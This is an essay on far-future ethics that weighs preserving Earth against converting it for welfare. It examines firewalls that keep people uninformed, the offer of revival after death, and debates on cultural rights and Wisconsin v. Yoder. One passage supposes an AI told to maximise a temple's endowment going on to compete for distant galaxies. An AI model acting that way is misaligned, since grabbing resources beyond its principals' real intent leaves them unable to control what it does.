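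Preservation can beat conversion even when stakes can be compared across theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that two theories can rank everything identically while one treats everything as more important. If the planner gives even 1 per cent credence to a preservation view on which keeping the solar system is worth 10³³ units, keeping it scores at least 10³¹ and beats conversion. She would need a reason to take that version of the preservation view seriously, and a welfarist could ask her to consider a higher-stakes version of welfarism too.

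## Who bears the cost of protection, and for how long

A planner who keeps the solar system as it is, whether from conviction or as a hedge, also decides how the people born there will live. In the innermost region of *Stratified Utopia*, people grow old and die much as we do, while people further out live for centuries. *Stratified Utopia* admits that this sacrifices individual welfare to values such as tradition and freedom, and that it seems unjust to the people whose lives go worse.

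A defender could argue that these people have lost nothing, because without the preserve they would never have existed. That may excuse the planners for bringing a girl into a world with leukaemia, but it does not excuse them for letting her die of it at six when they have a cure. The adults who founded the preserve may have accepted an early death in order to live as their grandparents did, but their children face the same risk without having had a say.

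### Keeping people in the dark

The author proposes "firewalls", barriers that stop information from travelling inwards towards the Earth, and gives three reasons for them. People near the Earth want a recognisably human life, not a science-fiction one. They might find it hard to care about ordinary things if they knew what was happening on the scale of galaxies. And beings further out could change these people's values by offering trades, presenting arguments or simply making their existence known.

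The second reason seems weak if the worry is only about scale, since we already know how small the Earth is and still care about things like weddings. Knowing about better lives would be harder to bear. A woman nursing her dying husband might despair if she learned that people a few light years away don't die, but she would also want to be told this more than anything else.

The third reason is better, because much cleverer minds could presumably talk a village out of its religion without giving it a good reason. But planners could block messages and visitors while telling everyone what lies beyond the barrier. Hiding it altogether would take a great deal of deceit. If collectors around the nearby stars darkened the night sky, the planners would have to ban telescopes or fake the view. The founders would also have to forget what they knew or lie to their children about it.

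Is someone free if she farms her grandparents' land because people have kept her from learning about any other life? Nobody threatens her, and she may be content. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas discusses a Malay fisherman's wife who has never considered living differently. He thinks she has the freedom that matters as long as nobody makes her live against her conscience. But nobody is hiding the alternatives from the fisherman's wife. The farmer is more like a patient whose surgeon conceals that a drug would work as well as the operation. We would not say that patient consented, even though she signed the form willingly.

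People can choose ignorance freely if they know roughly what they are giving up, as some do when they decline a genetic test. This suggests the barrier would be fairer if the planners told everyone the truth at 20 and let each person leave, stay, or stay and have the memory removed.

The tradition would then have to survive an informed choice. If a fifth of each generation left, couples would need an average of 2.5 children to keep numbers steady, which many communities could manage, but they would need 20 if nine in ten left. Some of those who left would probably have given in to temptation, as a believer might say. Still, if the planners keep the secret because they expect nearly everyone to leave, they are keeping the tradition going with people who would reject it if they knew the truth.

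### A better life after death

The second proposal is to move people outwards when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. They would wake up in a better physical world or as minds on a computer. Anyone who believes death should be final would stay dead.

Suppose a woman has 5 units of welfare a year for 80 years in the preserve and then 10 a year for 100,000 years elsewhere. If she had lived elsewhere from the start, she would have had 10 a year throughout, so she has lost 400 units out of about a million, or 0.04 per cent. Someone who counts only total welfare over a life would see almost no injustice in this.

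This works only if the woman who wakes up is the woman who died. Many people doubt that a computer copy of a mind would be the same person, and if they are right, the woman who was ill gets nothing. The problem is plainer in the author's alternative, where the planners could copy people during their lives, so that one version stays in the preserve and another moves away. When a reader asked whether people who want to live for ever would have to leave the Earth, the author imagined everyone staying there and having millions of copies in space. A man dying of cancer would still die, though he might be glad that his copies were well, as he would be for a twin brother.

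The exception for people who think death should be final is also awkward, because it respects beliefs they formed while the planners were hiding the fact that death was optional. These people may be among those who kept the old way of life most faithfully, yet they are the ones who get no compensation for it. The planners could wake such a person, explain everything and ask her what she wants, but if she sincerely thinks nobody should come back from the dead, they will already have wronged her by waking her.

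Her family would suffer too. Parents who bury a daughter would grieve for years, while the planners know she is alive and well. Few parents would be grateful for the secrecy when they found out.

### Culture, and the freedom to leave it

Liberal states already face a smaller version of this problem when a minority wants to keep its way of life and some of its members would be better off without it. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that liberals' own commitment to freedom gives them reason to protect minority cultures. People choose among options that their culture provides and makes meaningful, so they have less to choose from if it collapses. *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, Kukathas's survey article on the book, begins with Kymlicka's question of which society liberals mean when they call for a society of free and equal individuals. Kymlicka answers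 that most people mean their own nation, and would give up some wider freedom to preserve it.

One could reply that people need some culture, but not necessarily the one they were born into, and that a rich civilisation could offer a new one with far more options than any village has. Kymlicka compares leaving one's culture to taking a vow of perpetual poverty. Some people do it willingly, but it is too much to require of anyone. This is a good reason not to force anyone out of a way of life, though the argument is weaker for children who could grow up in either culture.

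Kymlicka also distinguishes between protecting a group from outsiders and letting it restrict its own members, and as a liberal he generally supports only the first. The first would include a rule that stops developers from buying up a reservation, and the second a rule that stops its members from reading newspapers. On this test, the boundary around a preserved Earth is acceptable, but a barrier that keeps its people ignorant is not.

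Kukathas (1992), in *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, rejected special rights for cultures. He thinks individuals are free to associate on almost any terms, including quite illiberal ones, provided that they may leave. He argues that the freedom to leave means something only if a wider society is willing to take them in. Kymlicka objected that a person could be formally free to leave even after her community had denied her literacy and any chance to learn about the outside world. A firewall would deny everyone inside it that chance to learn, so no one would know to leave, even if the outer regions welcomed anyone who arrived.

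The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that leaving a traditional community is hardest for those with the most reason to go. In many such communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that they should obey. A mother may have to leave her children behind. A woman who can't leave also has less say within the community, because people who can credibly threaten to leave tend to get a better hearing.

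A right to leave also doesn't help someone who wants to stay on fairer terms. Janet Halley, responding to Okin in Boston Review, discusses the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico. The tribe counted the children of men who married outsiders as members, but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children had grown up on the pueblo, sued and lost in 1978, when the Supreme Court left the matter to the tribe. Halley quotes Kymlicka's view that a liberal policy should define membership by integration into a culture rather than by descent, but she finds that test much harder to apply than he acknowledges. If outsiders impose that test, they protect the children by overriding the tribe's decision about who belongs to it.

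### Amish schooling

The best-known American case of this kind concerned three fathers in Wisconsin, two Old Order Amish and one Conservative Amish Mennonite. State law required children to attend school until they were 16, but the fathers took theirs out after the eighth grade, at 14 and 15. A county court fined them five dollars each. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for the fathers by six votes to one, according to Teaching American History's abridged text of the decision.

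Chief Justice Warren Burger held that only interests "of the highest order" could override the free exercise of religion. The Amish believe that salvation requires a life apart from the world, and expert witnesses said that high school could destroy their communities by taking children away in the years when they learn to farm and prepare for baptism. The state's requirement would have added only one or two years of lessons. The Amish were law-abiding and supported themselves without welfare payments.

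Wisconsin also argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this speculative, since nobody had shown that many left or that those who did became "burdens on society". But someone who leaves may burden no one and still have a poor life by her own standards. A girl who wanted to be a doctor but supported herself by cleaning houses would be a success by Burger's test.

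Burger's reasoning protects less than a traditionalist might hope. He said that the Amish would have lost if they had rejected modern life on philosophical grounds, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond. He also gave weight to their nearly three hundred years of consistent practice, so a ten-year-old commune with the same habits would probably have had to send its children to school. He thought that few other groups could make so strong a case.

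Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because the court had considered only the interests of the parents and the state. He thought children old enough to have their own views should be asked before their parents' religion was imposed on them, since a child kept out of high school might be "forever barred" from the wider world. According to Oyez, Oyez, Oh Yay, a site about court cases, he agreed with the result for Frieda Yoder, who had testified about her own views, but dissented over the other two children, who had not. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, notes that three other justices explicitly disagreed with Douglas.

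Asking a 14-year-old is better than not asking, although her answer may only repeat what her parents taught her. In a preserve with a firewall, nobody could ask her without giving away the secret. The Amish are much more open. Their children know that high schools exist, and in late adolescence they decide whether to accept baptism.

### What would survive reflection

A planner might hope to settle these questions by asking what people would want if they thought about them for long enough. The offer of a life after death depends on this test, as does any claim that worshippers would give up their mountain if they understood physics better.

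*Stratified Utopia* quotes part of an essay on the limits of idealised values, in which Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a vastly more intelligent and better-informed version of himself. This other Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain why, except that the patterns are a bit like happiness, and he thinks they probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith could create these patterns or a field of happy puppies. The other Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith doesn't know whether to believe him.

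If there are no moral facts apart from what we value, it is hard to say what he would be getting wrong. Someone might end up with different values depending on which book she read first. She can't choose the right method of reflection by asking which one her ideal self would prefer, because she needs a method to work out who that self is. Carlsmith concludes that our possible future selves are advisers, and that we can decide whether to trust them. So the pilgrim may listen to a version of herself who has lost interest in the mountain and still keep climbing it.

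Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay on convergence, doubt that people who reflected for a long time would end up agreeing. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most moral reflection so far has covered only the first few metres. Even two hedonists would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If moral facts exist, people might converge on the right beliefs and still not want to act on them.

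They also expect many people to ignore the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present but suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, you could no longer justify putting your partner before strangers. Most people would buy the present anyway. Others might accept only reflection that takes their religion for granted.

Attachments to holy places could easily last, but they might last because people refused to examine them, which is no evidence that the places deserve such attachment. A change in attitudes can be equally poor evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormons, who gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy federal pressure, after the church's president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but that doesn't show that they would have given it up through reflection alone.

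### When small wants grow

Attachments could also survive and become more demanding. *Stratified Utopia* gives a first-person account of imagining that the universe was ten times larger than we think. The part of the self that enjoys weekend parties didn't care, which suggests that ordinary wants stay local. But people think about distant galaxies abstractly, and might feel differently if someone offered them one.

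Learning more could also weaken believers' attachment to one place. In fundamental physics, no place or time is special, and it is not obvious from a physicist's description what makes a mountain the same mountain from one century to the next. A believer who accepted this might decide that there could be holy places around any star. Careless instructions could have the same effect even if nobody's beliefs changed. If a temple's trustees told an AI to make the temple's endowment as large as possible, the AI might compete for distant galaxies, even though the trustees only wanted enough money to maintain the roof.

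Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the more hopeful argument that rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return this would earn them $800 billion a year, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of those earnings. Future technology will also offer them more ways to spend money on themselves. Someone could want thousands of blissful copies of himself, or ever more shrines to his image. Believers who are content with one mountain today might want a temple in every galaxy once they can easily build that many.

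The optimisers therefore have a motive to keep the preserve's culture as it is. An agreement that gives them the distant stars is safer if the people on Earth never learn to want those stars. A firewall would help prevent that, as would altering people to keep their ambitions small. Someone who proposes such measures for the sake of tradition may really be protecting the optimisers' claim to the stars.

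### Deciding for everyone who comes later

In *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in an essay about AI and the control of future values, C. S. Lewis worried about a generation with the power to decide what all later people would value. He called the few people who would hold this power "conditioners". Lewis didn't object to handing on values as such. He compared a Roman father who believes that it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son to believe it, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. He thought the father was more like a poultry-keeper if he taught this without believing it, because he found his son's belief useful.

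By this standard, a village that brings up its children in its own faith is doing nothing sinister. Planners who don't share the faith, but arrange for the villagers to keep it because that makes the universe more interesting, are treating the villagers like livestock. Optimisers who fill a galaxy with minds that can never want anything but bliss do no better. Carlsmith points out that even a fair and democratic decision would have this problem if one generation made it for everybody, because the voters would be a tiny fraction of the people affected.

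Making our values permanent would also make our mistakes permanent. If a slave-owning society had done this in 1700, it might still have slaves. But leaving every decision open is also dangerous, because one generation can destroy something that no later generation can bring back.

When a loss would be permanent, there is a reason to wait even if the loss currently looks worth accepting. Suppose converting a holy place now would yield 10 units of value, and converting it a generation later would yield 9. Keeping it is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing, and the next generation will find out which.

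- Converting it now yields 10.
- Deciding now to keep it for ever yields 8 on average.
- Waiting yields 16 half the time and 9 the other half, or 12.5 on average.

The planners should wait, even though they would convert the place if they had to make a final decision today. Waiting has no advantage if nobody will ever learn anything relevant, which is a real possibility if Carlsmith is right that reflection may not have a single answer.

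We lose little by waiting if we are protecting matter. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so leaving it alone for a million years would use up only 0.02 per cent of its remaining light. But people can lose everything while they wait. A girl who dies at six gets nothing from a review of the policy a century later. Later people could undo some of the measures available to the planners much more fully than others.

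| Measure | What later people could still do | What they could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a holy mountain standing | Dismantle it | Whatever they could have made from it in the meantime |
| Dismantle it and keep a scan | Build a copy | The mountain itself |
| Hide better lives from people in the preserve | Tell everyone who is still alive | The choices of those who died without knowing |
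| Store the minds of the dead without waking them | Wake them or erase them | The years they spent in storage |
| Alter people so that they never want change | Reverse it, if outsiders are willing | The objections that people inside would have made |
| Let others settle the distant galaxies | Bargain for what is left | The galaxies already in use |

Practices fall somewhere between mountains and people. Hebrew had no native speakers for many centuries, until enthusiasts used its books to revive it as a spoken language. The revived language differs from the ancient one, and the revival needed a community that had never stopped reading and praying in Hebrew. A civilisation could keep good records of every ritual and still have nobody who knew what it was like to perform them sincerely.

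The planners could therefore protect places firmly and leave people free to change or abandon what they do there. But the people living around a mountain may one day want to remove it, and permanent protection would bind them to their ancestors' wishes. If any majority could repeal the protection, though, one careless generation could remove the mountain.

A compromise is to require several votes in a row for demolition. Suppose the people vote every 50 years, and each vote has a 10 per cent chance of producing a majority for demolition that they would later regret. If the votes are independent, the chance of three such majorities in a row is one in a thousand. But over a million years there would be 20,000 votes, and a run of three would almost certainly happen. Requiring ten in a row would cut the risk over the whole period to about two in a million, but people who had good reason to remove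 the mountain would have to wait 450 years after their first vote.
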